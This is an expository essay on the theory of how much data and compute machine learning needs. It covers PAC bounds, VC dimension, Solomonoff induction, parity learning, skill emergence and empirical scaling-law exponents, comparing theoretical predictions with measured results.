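Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that this many examples are enough, apart from a constant factor. His method takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data, and it removed a logarithmic factor that had separated the best general upper and lower bounds for decades. The lower bound shows that every learner needs about this many examples on some source of data. But it concerns the least favourable source, so, like NP-hardness, it is a weak guide to typical cases.

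### When no rule is perfect

Real data are noisy, and often even the best available rule makes mistakes, so the learner can't reject a rule for a single error. It has to estimate error rates accurately enough to tell a rule with a 20 per cent error rate from one with a 21 per cent error rate. With 1,600 examples, the measured error rate of the first rule typically varies by about one percentage point. Halving that variation takes 6,400 examples.

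When no rule is perfect, the number of examples needed to get within ε of the best rule's error rate grows as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Halving ε therefore takes about four times as much data, instead of about twice as much when a perfect rule exists. Zou (2026) states both rates in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*. For a finite set of 1,000-bit rules, with ε and δ both at 1 per cent, the formula in the University of British Columbia lecture notes *2 finite classes* gives about 14 million examples, compared with about 70,000 when a perfect rule exists.

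Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, worked out how one rate turns into the other. Let L* be the error rate of the best rule, n the number of examples, and x = (d + ln(1/δ))/n. Apart from small changes inside the logarithm, their learner's error exceeds L* by at most

c(√(L*x) + x)

where c is a constant. When data are scarce, the second term is the larger, and doubling the data halves it. Once x falls below L*, the square root takes over, and halving it takes four times the data. A learner can therefore get proportional returns early on and poorer ones later, with no change in the task or the method.

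The constant c in the theorem is 200 million, so even for the simplest set of rules, the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent until the learner has seen more than 200 million examples. Theorems like this establish how data needs grow, but they are a poor guide to the amount of data needed in practice.

### From parameters to compute

Applying the theory to neural networks requires knowing their VC dimension. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. For W parameters in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. At a fixed depth, this maximum is nearly proportional to the number of parameters. Going from one billion parameters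 to two billion multiplies W log W by about 2.07.

Depth matters because a parameter with unlimited precision can hold a lot of information in its digits, and additional layers can read those digits out. Bartlett and colleagues used this trick to prove their lower bound. But real computers store parameters with limited precision. At 16 bits each, W parameters can represent at most 2^(16W) different networks, so ln|H| is at most about 11W, regardless of depth. Under either way of counting, a network with twice the parameters should need about twice the data.

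If the data D grow in proportion to the parameters N, so that D = kN, the formula C ≈ 6ND becomes

C ≈ 6kN²

Compute then grows as the square of model size, as it does under Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla rule. The proportional view therefore predicts returns proportional to data. It predicts lower returns to compute, but still far better ones than the steep-cost view does.

Ajeya Cotra used reasoning of this kind in her 2020 "biological anchors" forecast for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The forecast estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. In part of it, Cotra based the model's size on estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, and assumed that data needs grow somewhat more slowly than in proportion to parameters. The exponent matters over a large extrapolation. A model a thousand times larger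 requires a million times the compute if data needs are proportional to parameters, but about 250,000 times if they grow as the 0.8 power of the parameter count.

### A different route to the same proportion

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, also arrive at data in proportion to model size, but not because larger networks are harder to pin down. In their model, a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer generates the data, and a network of limited width tries to imitate it. They prove that the reducible error is no larger than the sum of two terms. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it has the form

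A/D + B/N

The first term is error from having too little data, and the second is error from using too small a network. A and B depend on the length of the inputs and the complexity of the source. For a fixed amount of compute, the sum is smallest when the two terms are about the same size, so the best N and the best D each grow as the square root of compute. Halving the bound on the error therefore takes four times the compute, and cutting it to about a tenth takes a hundred times the compute, with ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

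In this model, the data term grows only logarithmically with network size, so making the network much larger without adding data does little harm. VC theory would suggest that the larger network needs far more data to avoid fitting noise. Data should still grow with parameters, because using the whole compute budget on one leaves the error from the other unchanged. The proportion is therefore a rule for dividing a compute budget, and it doesn't mean that a large network will fail with less data.

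The answers in Jeon and Van Roy's model are partly random, yet doubling the data still halves the first term. So noise alone doesn't mean that halving the error takes four times as much data. In this model, the learner is scored on the probabilities it predicts, and a large enough network can approximate the true probabilities arbitrarily closely.

The result applies only to an upper bound on the error, which Jeon and Van Roy conjecture is close to the true error. It covers only networks with one hidden layer and assumes perfect Bayesian inference, in which the learner weighs every possible network by how well it accounts for the data. It measures computation only as the number of parameters times the number of examples. An earlier version, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), suggested that as inputs get longer, a larger share of the computing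 budget should go to the model.

The equal split agrees with the one that Hoffmann and colleagues found in experiments, but this supports the theory less than it seems to, because any formula with one term for data and one for parameters gives an equal split if both terms shrink with the same exponent, whether that exponent is 1 or 0.1. The theory could therefore be right about how to divide compute between data and parameters but badly wrong about how much error falls as compute grows. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024), a longer treatment, acknowledges that its error bound differs considerably from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. The theory's exponent of 0.5 for compute is also ten times the one that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

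### Short programs and long searches

These compute estimates all assume that training finds a good rule after processing each example once or a few times. Algorithmic information theory can separate the amount of data needed to learn a rule from the amount of computation needed to find it.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) describes an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method uses every program that could have produced the data so far and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. A program of length l bits has a weight of 2^(−l), so shorter programs count for more. If the shortest program for the true source has K bits, that program starts with a weight of about 2^(−K). The predictor therefore gives the data at least about 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source gives them. This means that its total logarithmic loss is at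 most about K bits more than that of a predictor that knows the source, however long the data continue.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives an explicit limit for a source with no randomness. The probabilities that the predictor assigns to wrong symbols, summed over the whole infinite sequence, total at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. If K is 1,000, the predictor can give the right symbol less than even odds at most 1,386 times. The limit is proportional to K, so a source that takes twice as many bits to describe allows twice as many such failures. This holds for every source without randomness that a computer could simulate.

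No computer can run the method, however, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. Leonid Levin devised a computable search procedure for problems whose solutions are quick to check. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of length l a share of the time equal to 2^(−l). Each additional bit halves a program's share and so doubles the time it takes to finish. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), the total time is at most 2^(l+1) times what a program of length l that solves the problem takes to run and have its answer checked.

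| Length of the program | Most times the ideal predictor can give the right symbol less than even odds | Levin search time, as a multiple of the program's own time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 13 | About 2,000 |
| 20 bits | 27 | About 2 million |
| 40 bits | 55 | About 2 trillion |
| 80 bits | 110 | About 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

The data needed to learn a program grows in proportion to the program's length, but the time needed to find it with a search such as Levin search grows exponentially. For an 80-bit program, which is as long as ten characters of ordinary text, Levin search could need about four times the compute that trained Chinchilla, even if running and checching a program took only one operation.

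The exponential time is an upper limit for Levin search and doesn't show that every method must take so long. Levin search is close to the worst way to look for a rule because it gets no information from a program that almost works, whereas neural network training uses the size and direction of each error to improve the parameters. Hutter notes that Jürgen Schmidhuber made practical variants of Levin search that reuse parts of earlier solutions and work up from easy problems to hard ones.

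For some learning problems, though, there is good evidence that a learner can have enough data but be unable to use them in a reasonable time. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In the planted clique problem, the task is to find a group of people who all know each other, hidden in a large random network of acquaintances. Some hidden groups are large enough to identify in principle but seem too small for any fast algorithm to find. In problems of this type, a stronger signal or more data can make up for limited computation.

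A limit on one class of fast algorithms may not apply to others. Maleki and colleagues describe the problem of recovering a hidden pattern in a four-dimensional array with p entries along each side. One widely studied class of algorithms, which uses only noisy averages of the data, needs about p³ samples even when the array is symmetric. Another fast method needs only about p². When p is 1,000, the first needs about a billion samples and the second about a million. Maleki and colleagues consider it an open question how such gaps appear in modern learning systems.

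### What approximation does to the guarantee

A trained language model can at best approximate an ideal predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee still holds for an approximation. If the model's total loss, averaged over sources in proportion to their weights, is within η bits of the ideal, then its additional prediction error, averaged in the same way, is only of the order of η. On the least favourable source, the additional error can be of the order of η × 2^K.

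With η at 0.001 and a source of 30 bits, the ideal predictor's total error is of the order of 30, while the approximate model's could be of the order of a million. The approximate model's error can be this large because a complex source has very little weight in the average, so the model can predict it very badly for a long time and hardly raise its average loss. Li and Teng's proof uses this weakness by altering the predictor's behaviour only after an opening to which the ideal predictor assigns very low probability, but which one particular source always produces.

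Proportional returns are therefore a fairly safe assumption for tasks as common in use as they were in training, but much less so for rare, complicated ones. For cases in between, Li and Teng show that the error is at most of the order of log C + Cη if no task is more than C times as common in use as in training. They see this as a reason to add synthetic examples of important tasks that are scarce in the training data. For forecasters, this bound means that falling average loss is weak evidence of progress on unusual problems.

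### Networks that memorise random labels

A well-known experiment casts doubt on inferring how much data a network needs from its number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained ordinary image-recognition networks on a standard set of images with randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted those labels perfectly. When trained on the correct labels, the same kinds of network also fitted the training images and classified most new images correctly.

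This is a problem for VC theory. Suppose there are ten categories. A network that has memorised random labels can only guess on new images, so it will get about 90 per cent of them wrong. A classical bound on the error depends on the set of rules the network can represent, the number of examples and the error on the training data, all of which are the same whether the labels are random or correct. Since the bound must hold for random labels, it has to allow an error of about 90 per cent for correct labels too, and refining its constants can't change that.

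The bounds are even looser in practice. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters that fits 50,000 images perfectly, the finite-set formula gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 22,000 per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

The theorems are still true, but they no longer give a reason to think that a network with N parameters needs data in proportion to N. The upper bound shows that this much data is enough, and the lower bound shows that some conceivable data source would require it, but image recognition evidently requires much less. VC theory alone therefore can't support an assumption like Cotra's, which has to rest on measurements of how networks behave.

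### Measuring what the network has learned

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that the experiment discredits certain measures of complexity and leaves the rest of learning theory intact. What matters, he argues, is which rules a learner prefers, and a learner can allow every rule and still prefer simple ones. The bound he uses gives each rule h a weight P(h), chosen before seeing the data. For error rates between 0 and 1, with natural logarithms, it is

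error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If simple rules get more weight, as in Solomonoff's method, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the length of the rule's shortest description in bits, times ln 2. Nobody can compute the shortest description, but the size of a compressed file of the trained network can stand in for it. The bound still holds if the weights P(h) don't match the rules the learner actually favors, but a poor match makes it looser.

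If a trained network fits a million examples with yes-or-no labels and can be compressed to 20,000 bits, its error on new data is at most about 8 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. A network that has memorised a million random labels must contain about a million bits, because random labels can't be compressed. The bound is then 59 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Unlike the VC bound, this bound can be lower for a network that has found a pattern than for one that has memorised noise, even if both have the same number of parameters.

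We still need to explain why training should find compressible networks when so many others fit the data equally well. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give a partial answer with an example simple enough to solve. They fit polynomials to noisy samples from a smooth curve. As they add coefficients, the error on new points falls, rises to a peak when there are as many coefficients as samples, and then falls again, a pattern known as *double descent*. With more coefficients than samples, infinitely many polynomials fit the data perfectly, and the usual training method, started from zero, finds the one with the smallest coefficients. Given how Lavie and colleagues write the polynomials, this favours the low-degree terms, which capture the curve, over the high-degree terms, which mostly absorb the noise.

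Wilson makes the same point with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that increases for higher-degree terms. This model fits simple data sensibly and can also fit pure noise perfectly, so the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues observed is not peculiar to neural networks. The explanation is less complete for large networks. Lavie and colleagues call it a hypothesis that standard training methods tend to find simpler solutions, and a substantial gap remains between what theorists can prove about deep networks and what experiments show.

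On this account, the number of examples needed for a given gap between training error and error on new data is still proportional to what must be learned, measured by the compressed size of what the network has learned. That number may be far lower than the parameter count suggests. Halving the gap at the same compressed size takes four times as much data.

Researchers have extended these bounds to large language models, and Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues and by Finzi and colleagues (2025). The extension required some new mathematics because the loss on a single token has no upper limit and the tokens in a text depend on one another. The bounds are *non-vacuous*, meaning they guarantee better performance than random guessing, even for models with billions of parameters. Wilson also describes this framework as consistent with the Chinchilla scaling laws.

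That is a considerable improvement on a guarantee of 22,000 per cent, but it has limited use for forecasting. To compute the bound, a researcher trains the model, measures its loss on the training data and compresses the trained model. The bound then limits how much worse the model will do on new text from the same source. To predict the returns from a model ten times larger, the researcher would need to know its training loss and compressed size in advance, which the bound does not provide.

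## The argument that abilities arrive at thresholds

On some learning problems, nearly all the difficulty is in finding the right rule. A network trained on one of these problems performs no better than chance for most of its training, then improves rapidly. The threshold view is that AI abilities in general develop this way.

### A rule with no partial credit

The standard example is *parity*. Each input is a string of n bits, of which only k matter. The label depends on whether an even or an odd number of those k bits are 1, and the learner has to find out which k bits matter. If n is 50, there are 19,600 possible sets of 3 bits and about 15.9 million possible sets of 6.

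Identifying the right subset takes very few examples, because each one eliminates about half of the wrong subsets that remain. By the union bound, 21 correctly labelled examples are enough to identify a subset of size 3 with 99 per cent confidence, and 31 are enough for a subset of size 6.

The search is hard because a nearly correct guess does no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose six bits matter and the learner has found five of them. Its prediction is right when the sixth bit is 0 and wrong when it is 1, so it is right half the time, no more often than if it had found none of them.

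This is a serious obstacle for any method that learns from averages over examples. Theorists study these methods with *statistical queries*, in which the learner asks for the average of some quantity between −1 and 1 and gets an answer with a small error. The parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so the squares of a query's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. If answers can be off by 0.1, then at most 100 subsets can have a correlation large enough to detect. For all the others, the answer can be the same as if the labels were random, so a query may rule out only 100 subsets. At that rate, checking every subset takes about 196 queries when k is 3 and about 159,000 when k is 6. For a fixed k, the number of queries grows as n to the power k.

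Neural networks normally learn from averages too. Each step of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual training method, adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on a batch of examples. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that with a constant level of noise, the number of steps must grow as n to a power proportional to k, whatever the design of the network.

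Methods that don't rely on averages can sometimes be much faster. If every label is correct, Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset quickly because it treats each example as an exact equation. But it fails if even a small proportion of the labels are wrong, and theorists believe that the number of steps any method needs then grows roughly as fast as SGD's. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this belief.

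### Progress that does not appear in the loss

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on parity problems with 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 determined the answer. Each training step used a new batch of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination of settings, at least one step size led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. Small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. In almost all cases, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly.

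Barak and colleagues found evidence that the network was not searching through the subsets at random, although a random search would also produce a long flat stretch and a sudden success. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but they saw no early successes in a million runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting parameters and much less on which examples it saw. And while the loss was flat, the largest change in any of the network's weights since the start of training rose steadily.

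The weights move because the average gradient, which SGD follows, differs slightly for the bits that matter. For even k and a simple choice of starting weights, this difference is of the order of n^(−(k−1)/2). With about 50 bits, that is 1 part in 350 when k is 4 and 1 part in 18,000 when k is 6. The random variation in an average over m examples is about 1/√m, so detecting the difference takes roughly 125,000 examples when k is 4 and 300 million when k is 6, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. SGD amplifies the difference gradually, and predictions improve only near the end. For an idealised network, Barak and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least 49 per cent for nearly all the time before training succeeds.

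When a network learns parity, more training on a given problem barely improves performance until a threshold, where nearly all the improvement arrives. Each additional relevant bit multiplies the computation required by roughly n. Widening the network helped only up to a point, because the amplification has to happen sequentially. The exponent on n also grew on larger problems, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the small ones would have expected success too early.

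### When easier parts make a hard rule learnable

A network can learn some rules of this kind much faster if the data also reward it for finding part of the answer. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of the same four hidden bits. If bits take the values +1 and −1, parity is simply their product, so one function is z₁z₂z₃z₄. The other is a "staircase":

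z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

A network can detect z₁ alone because the first term depends only on z₁. Once it has found z₁, the second term makes z₂ easy to detect, and so on. For an input of d bits, the staircase takes about d steps of SGD and the single product takes about d³. With 100 bits, that is about a hundred steps compared with about a million, ignoring constant factors.

The *leap complexity* of a function is the largest number of new bits that the learner has to find at once when the terms are learned in the most favourable order. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, with some exceptions, learning a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps if L is at least 2, and about d steps if L is 1. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks, but only for some functions of normally distributed inputs and with a modified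 form of training.

In one of their experiments, the input had 100 bits and the target was a sum of four products, containing the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the relevant bits. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before each drop. The largest leap is 5, from 9 bits to 14, which by the conjecture takes on the order of 100⁴ (100 million) steps. Learning the 14-bit product without the shorter ones would take on the order of 10²⁶ steps, more than the number of operations in Chinchilla's entire training.

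The threshold for an ability can thus move by many orders of magnitude depending on the other training data. A forecaster who looks only at how hard the final task is may badly overestimate the resources needed. Researchers don't yet know how often natural text provides such a staircase. They also don't know how often real tasks contain anything like parity, a question Barak and colleagues leave to future work.

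### Competence at combinations of skills

Many useful abilities combine simpler ones, and there are far too many combinations for training data to include them all. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion sets of four. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that models still become competent at combinations almost as fast as at single skills.

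In their framework, text consists of short passages, and understanding each passage requires k skills drawn at random from a large set. A *skill graph* links each passage to the skills it requires. In one of their examples, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To work out who "they" are, a reader needs to resolve pronouns, follow the word "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. Multiple-choice questions test the model's understanding, and the model's competence at a skill is its success rate on passages that require that skill.

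The theory doesn't describe training. It assumes that reducible loss keeps following a scaling law and that the model's average loss on the questions closely tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text. In the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the exponents are 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens, so using ten times as many of each roughly halves the reducible loss. Training compute is about six times the product of parameters and tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so this takes 100 times the compute.

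If the model's average loss on the questions is δ per passage, and a loss of at least ½ counts as a mistake, then the model makes mistakes on at most a fraction 2δ of the passages. These could be any passages, even ones that all involve the same few skills. Because the skills are spread randomly over an enormous number of passages, almost certainly no set of passages of this size involves a large share of the skills much more often than average. Most skills must therefore have a low error rate.

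Suppose a larger model has half the loss, and the passages are joined at random into pairs. Each joined passage has twice the loss of a single one, so the average loss is again δ. Each joined passage also requires 2k random skills, which can be treated as k random pairs of skills. The same calculation then gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills as it did for single skills. Halving the loss again extends the guarantee to sets of four skills, and a third halving extends it to sets of eight.

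Each doubling of the number of skills in a combination therefore takes about 100 times the compute, so sets of eight take about a million times the compute that single skills do. The returns are low if we measure them by the number of skills in a combination, but enormous if we count the possible combinations, because 10,000 skills form more than 10²⁷ sets of eight.

The argument's least certain assumption is the link between reducible loss and understanding, because the loss also includes errors in predicting names, spelling and formatting, and the share due to misunderstanding may change as models grow. To support the link, Arora and Goyal prove that at any point in the text, there is a somewhat artificial question that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε), where ε is the reducible loss at that point. Halving ε lowers this limit by only 29 per cent, but the argument about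 pairs requires the loss on the questions to halve.

Random mixing is also a strong assumption. Skills in real text occur in clusters, and a passage that requires contract law is more likely to require formal English than organic chemistry. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters such as news and mathematics, but their theory can't predict how fast the loss will fall in each. In the proof, the two skills in a pair can come from unrelated passages that have been joined together. A model could meet the guarantee by handling each passage well, without being able to apply one skill to the output of another, as writing a long proof or a computer program requires.

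Even if all its assumptions hold, the theory doesn't show that abilities appear suddenly. When the model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of passages, the basic method guarantees no competence if each passage requires two skills, but some if each requires four. This threshold is in what the method can prove, and actual competence may have been rising all along. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually.

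### How many thresholds make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how sudden gains on individual skills can add up to a smooth fall in average loss. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, or *quanta*, which a model has either learned or not, and that models learn the most frequently used pieces first. In their model, the k-th most frequently used piece is used in a share of cases proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive constant. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law.

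If every missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever it is needed, the reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the skills that the model lacks. After it has learned the n most common skills, this is proportional to

1/(n+1)^(1+a) + 1/(n+2)^(1+a) + … ≈ 1/(a nᵃ)

If we approximate the sum with an integral, the reducible loss falls as n^−a, which is a power law even though the model learns each skill all at once.

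If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^−a. The n-th skill appears in the data in proportion to D × n^−(1+a). If a model needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, the number of skills learned therefore grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). Putting both exponents into the formula for an optimally divided budget gives an exponent of a/(2+a) for compute.

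Hutter had already obtained the data exponent from a simpler model in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). In that model, each example has a single feature, and the learner gets it right if it has seen that feature before, so the error is the chance that a new example has an unfamiliar feature. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), researchers studying how people improve at debugging, assembly and repair work independently arrived at a/(1+a). The formula evidently follows from the frequencies of the things to be learned and needs no assumptions specific to neural networks, so a power law in a network's loss is only weak evidence that the network learns in discrete steps.

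The table uses a = 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured for a family of language models.

| Skills learned | Parameters needed | Data needed | Compute needed | Reducible loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 10 times | 12 times | About 120 times | 83% |
| 100 times as many | 100 times | About 150 times | About 15,000 times | 68% |
| 1,000 times as many | 1,000 times | About 1,800 times | About 1.8 million times | 56% |

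If capability means the number of skills learned, this model gives proportional returns to parameters and almost proportional returns to data. If it means reducible loss, the same training runs show very steeply diminishing returns. Each individual skill has a threshold. The views that returns diminish steeply, that they are proportional, and that abilities arrive at thresholds can therefore all be right about the same network. Which view matters most depends partly on the value of rare skills, since each new skill is useful less often than the ones before it. Theorem proving accounts for a tiny share of text, but its share of the value may be much larger.

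The smooth power law depends on some skills being more common than others. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* considers K equally common skills and finds that the share still unlearned after D examples falls as e^(−D/K). With 1,000 skills that each need one example, 37 per cent remain unlearned after 1,000 examples and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. Skills that build on one another can also produce a threshold in the overall curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data generated by rules nested in L levels and finds that the error follows an S-shaped curve. The error falls steeply after about vmᴸ examples, where v is the number of symbols and m is the number of alternative rules for each symbol. If m is 10, each additional level requires ten times as much data.

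### Evidence from artificial tasks and language models

Michaud and colleagues tested their model on 500 parity tasks of unequal frequency. Each task depended on 3 of 100 bits, and extra bits in the input identified the task. Small networks learned the individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell as a power law in line with the predicted exponents. This shows that the mechanism can work, though the researchers had built separate skills and the right frequencies into the data.

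The evidence from language models is much less clear. Michaud and colleagues examined seven of the Pythia models, which have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at a certain model size, but on most it improved over several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many skills with different thresholds, but acknowledge that learning may simply be gradual. They had only one training run at each size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

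They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose loss responded similarly to changes in the parameters. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If group size reflects how often the model uses a skill, the sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

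This agrees with the prediction, but it is a weak test. The range from −1.04 to −1.44 corresponds to values of a from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss takes about 5 times the parameters if a is 0.44, but more than 30 million times if a is 0.04. The method also assumes that each token depends on a single skill, which the researchers' own results suggest is usually false.

Later work has questioned other parts of the model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, so networks learn the skills faster than predicted. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats the quantization model as a special case of a broader theory, in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Both papers would keep the link between rare skills and slow improvement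 but change the timing of individual gains.

### Models that predict each transition

Michaud and colleagues assumed that skills appear abruptly, without deriving this from how networks train. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) provides a mechanism. In its simplified network, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters from different layers. When both are small, each changes slowly, but growth in one speeds up growth in the other. Each skill's strength therefore follows an S-shaped curve, and common skills rise first. The overall loss has the same exponents as in the quantization model, including a/(2+a) for compute.

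The model can also predict when later skills will appear. Nam and colleagues measured how quickly a real two-layer network learned one parity task, then used that to predict its progress on a set of five tasks with a = 0.6. The time the k-th skill takes to appear should grow as k^(1+a), so the second should take about 3 times as long as the first and the fifth about 13 times as long. The predictions matched the network's behaviour fairly well, although the network took longer than predicted to perfect each skill. Similar predictions worked when the limiting resource was data or network width, with about 800 examples and 4 hidden units needed per skill. The results for width varied a lot because the network sometimes learned a rare skill before a common one.

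In Nam and colleagues' model, the skills never interfere with one another. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Ren, Nichani and colleagues study a two-layer "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" network, where any student unit may initially be drawn towards several teacher units at once. They prove that SGD still learns the teacher's units almost independently, each in a sharp transition after a long plateau.

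The student learns the teacher's units in order of how much each contributes to the teacher's output. If the p-th unit has a weight proportional to p^−β, with β greater than ½, the student learns it after a time proportional to p^β. The total squared error falls smoothly as time to the power −(2β−1)/β, until the student's limited width stops progress. When β is 1, the tenth unit takes ten times as long as the first, and doubling the training time halves the error. The proof by Ren and colleagues makes the argument more rigorous, but it requires normally distributed inputs and teacher units that respond to entirely separate directions in the data, and language skills are unlikely to be so neatly separated.

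### Forecasting a single ability

According to Michaud and colleagues, one could forecast a future ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. If a skill needs τ examples and is relevant to a fraction p of the data, its threshold is at D = τ/p. A skill that needs 800 examples and is relevant to one passage in a billion would appear after about 800 billion passages. If developers choose data in which relevant passages are ten times as common, the threshold falls to about 80 billion passages, without any change in the scaling law for average loss.

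However, neither τ nor p is known for most abilities of interest. Nam and colleagues could predict later skills from the first skill because they knew the frequencies and had made all the skills equally difficult. Real skills differ in difficulty, and the parity results show that they could differ enormously. A skill's difficulty also depends on which easier skills the model has already learned.

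For simple networks, theorists can sometimes estimate a threshold before training. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) bases its estimate on the probability that a network with random parameters would already come close to the target function. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of one over that probability, so a target a thousand times less likely to arise by chance requires only a fixed number of additional examples. But the method requires writing down the target function, which nobody can do for an ability such as planning a research project.

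Watching a model's internal state during training might give some warning. In the parity experiments, the weights moved steadily while the loss was flat, so someone who knew what to measure could have seen the transition coming. Barak and colleagues knew what to measure because they had a complete mathematical description of the task. A flat test score is therefore poor evidence that a model is making no progress towards an ability, but it isn't evidence that the ability is about to appear either. (A sudden jump in a score can also come from the way the test is marked.)

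It is easier to forecast how many abilities will arrive than which ones. Suppose a test has 600 equally difficult tasks, each requiring one skill, and the skills' frequencies are spread evenly on a log scale from one in a thousand to one in a billion. Ten times as much data lets a model learn skills that are ten times rarer, so each tenfold increase adds about 100 tasks to its score. The total score therefore grows logarithmically with data, even though each task has a sharp threshold. If 500 of the skills instead had frequencies close to one in a million, most of the improvement would come at once. A forecaster who knew only the average loss could not tell the two tests apart beforehand.

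## What scaling experiments measured against what theory predicted

Learning theory predicts an exponent for data of 1 if one of the candidate rules is perfect, and 0.5 if none is. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the technology company Baidu compared these predictions with results from real applications. They took leading systems for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, divided each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size, and looked for the model size that did best on each portion. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

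Once a training set was large enough for the model to do better than guessing, its error followed a power law in all four fields. Most of the exponents were well below 0.5.

| Task and measure of error | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of learning theory when no rule is perfect | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Images: right label missing from the five best guesses | 0.488 | 4.1 times |
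| Images: best guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech: wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation: wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word: loss | 0.066 | About 39,000 times |

The two image rows describe the same networks. Allowing five guesses instead of one brings the exponent almost up to the theoretical value, so a system's rate of improvement has no single exponent and depends on how errors are counted. Next-word prediction, the task today's language models train on, gave the poorest returns.

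Hestness and colleagues expected the error to level off eventually at a floor caused by wrong labels and real randomness, but none of their applications had reached it. Whether the formula includes such a floor makes a large difference to the exponent. When they held the translation model's size fixed, they added a constant for the error that this model could never remove, and got exponents of 0.30 and 0.36. When they let the model grow with the data and fitted a power law without a constant, they got 0.128.

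### Kaplan's laws and their predicted breakdown

Kaplan and colleagues made similar measurements in 2020 for transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and also measured the effect of compute. They found exponents of 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent.

Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their formulas could not all remain true. They estimated that an efficient developer would spend most additional compute on larger models and add data only slowly. Eventually, the compute formula would predict a lower loss than the data formula allows for that amount of text. The two curves cross at about 9 × 10²³ operations, though they thought this could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Training Chinchilla two years later took about two thirds of that amount.

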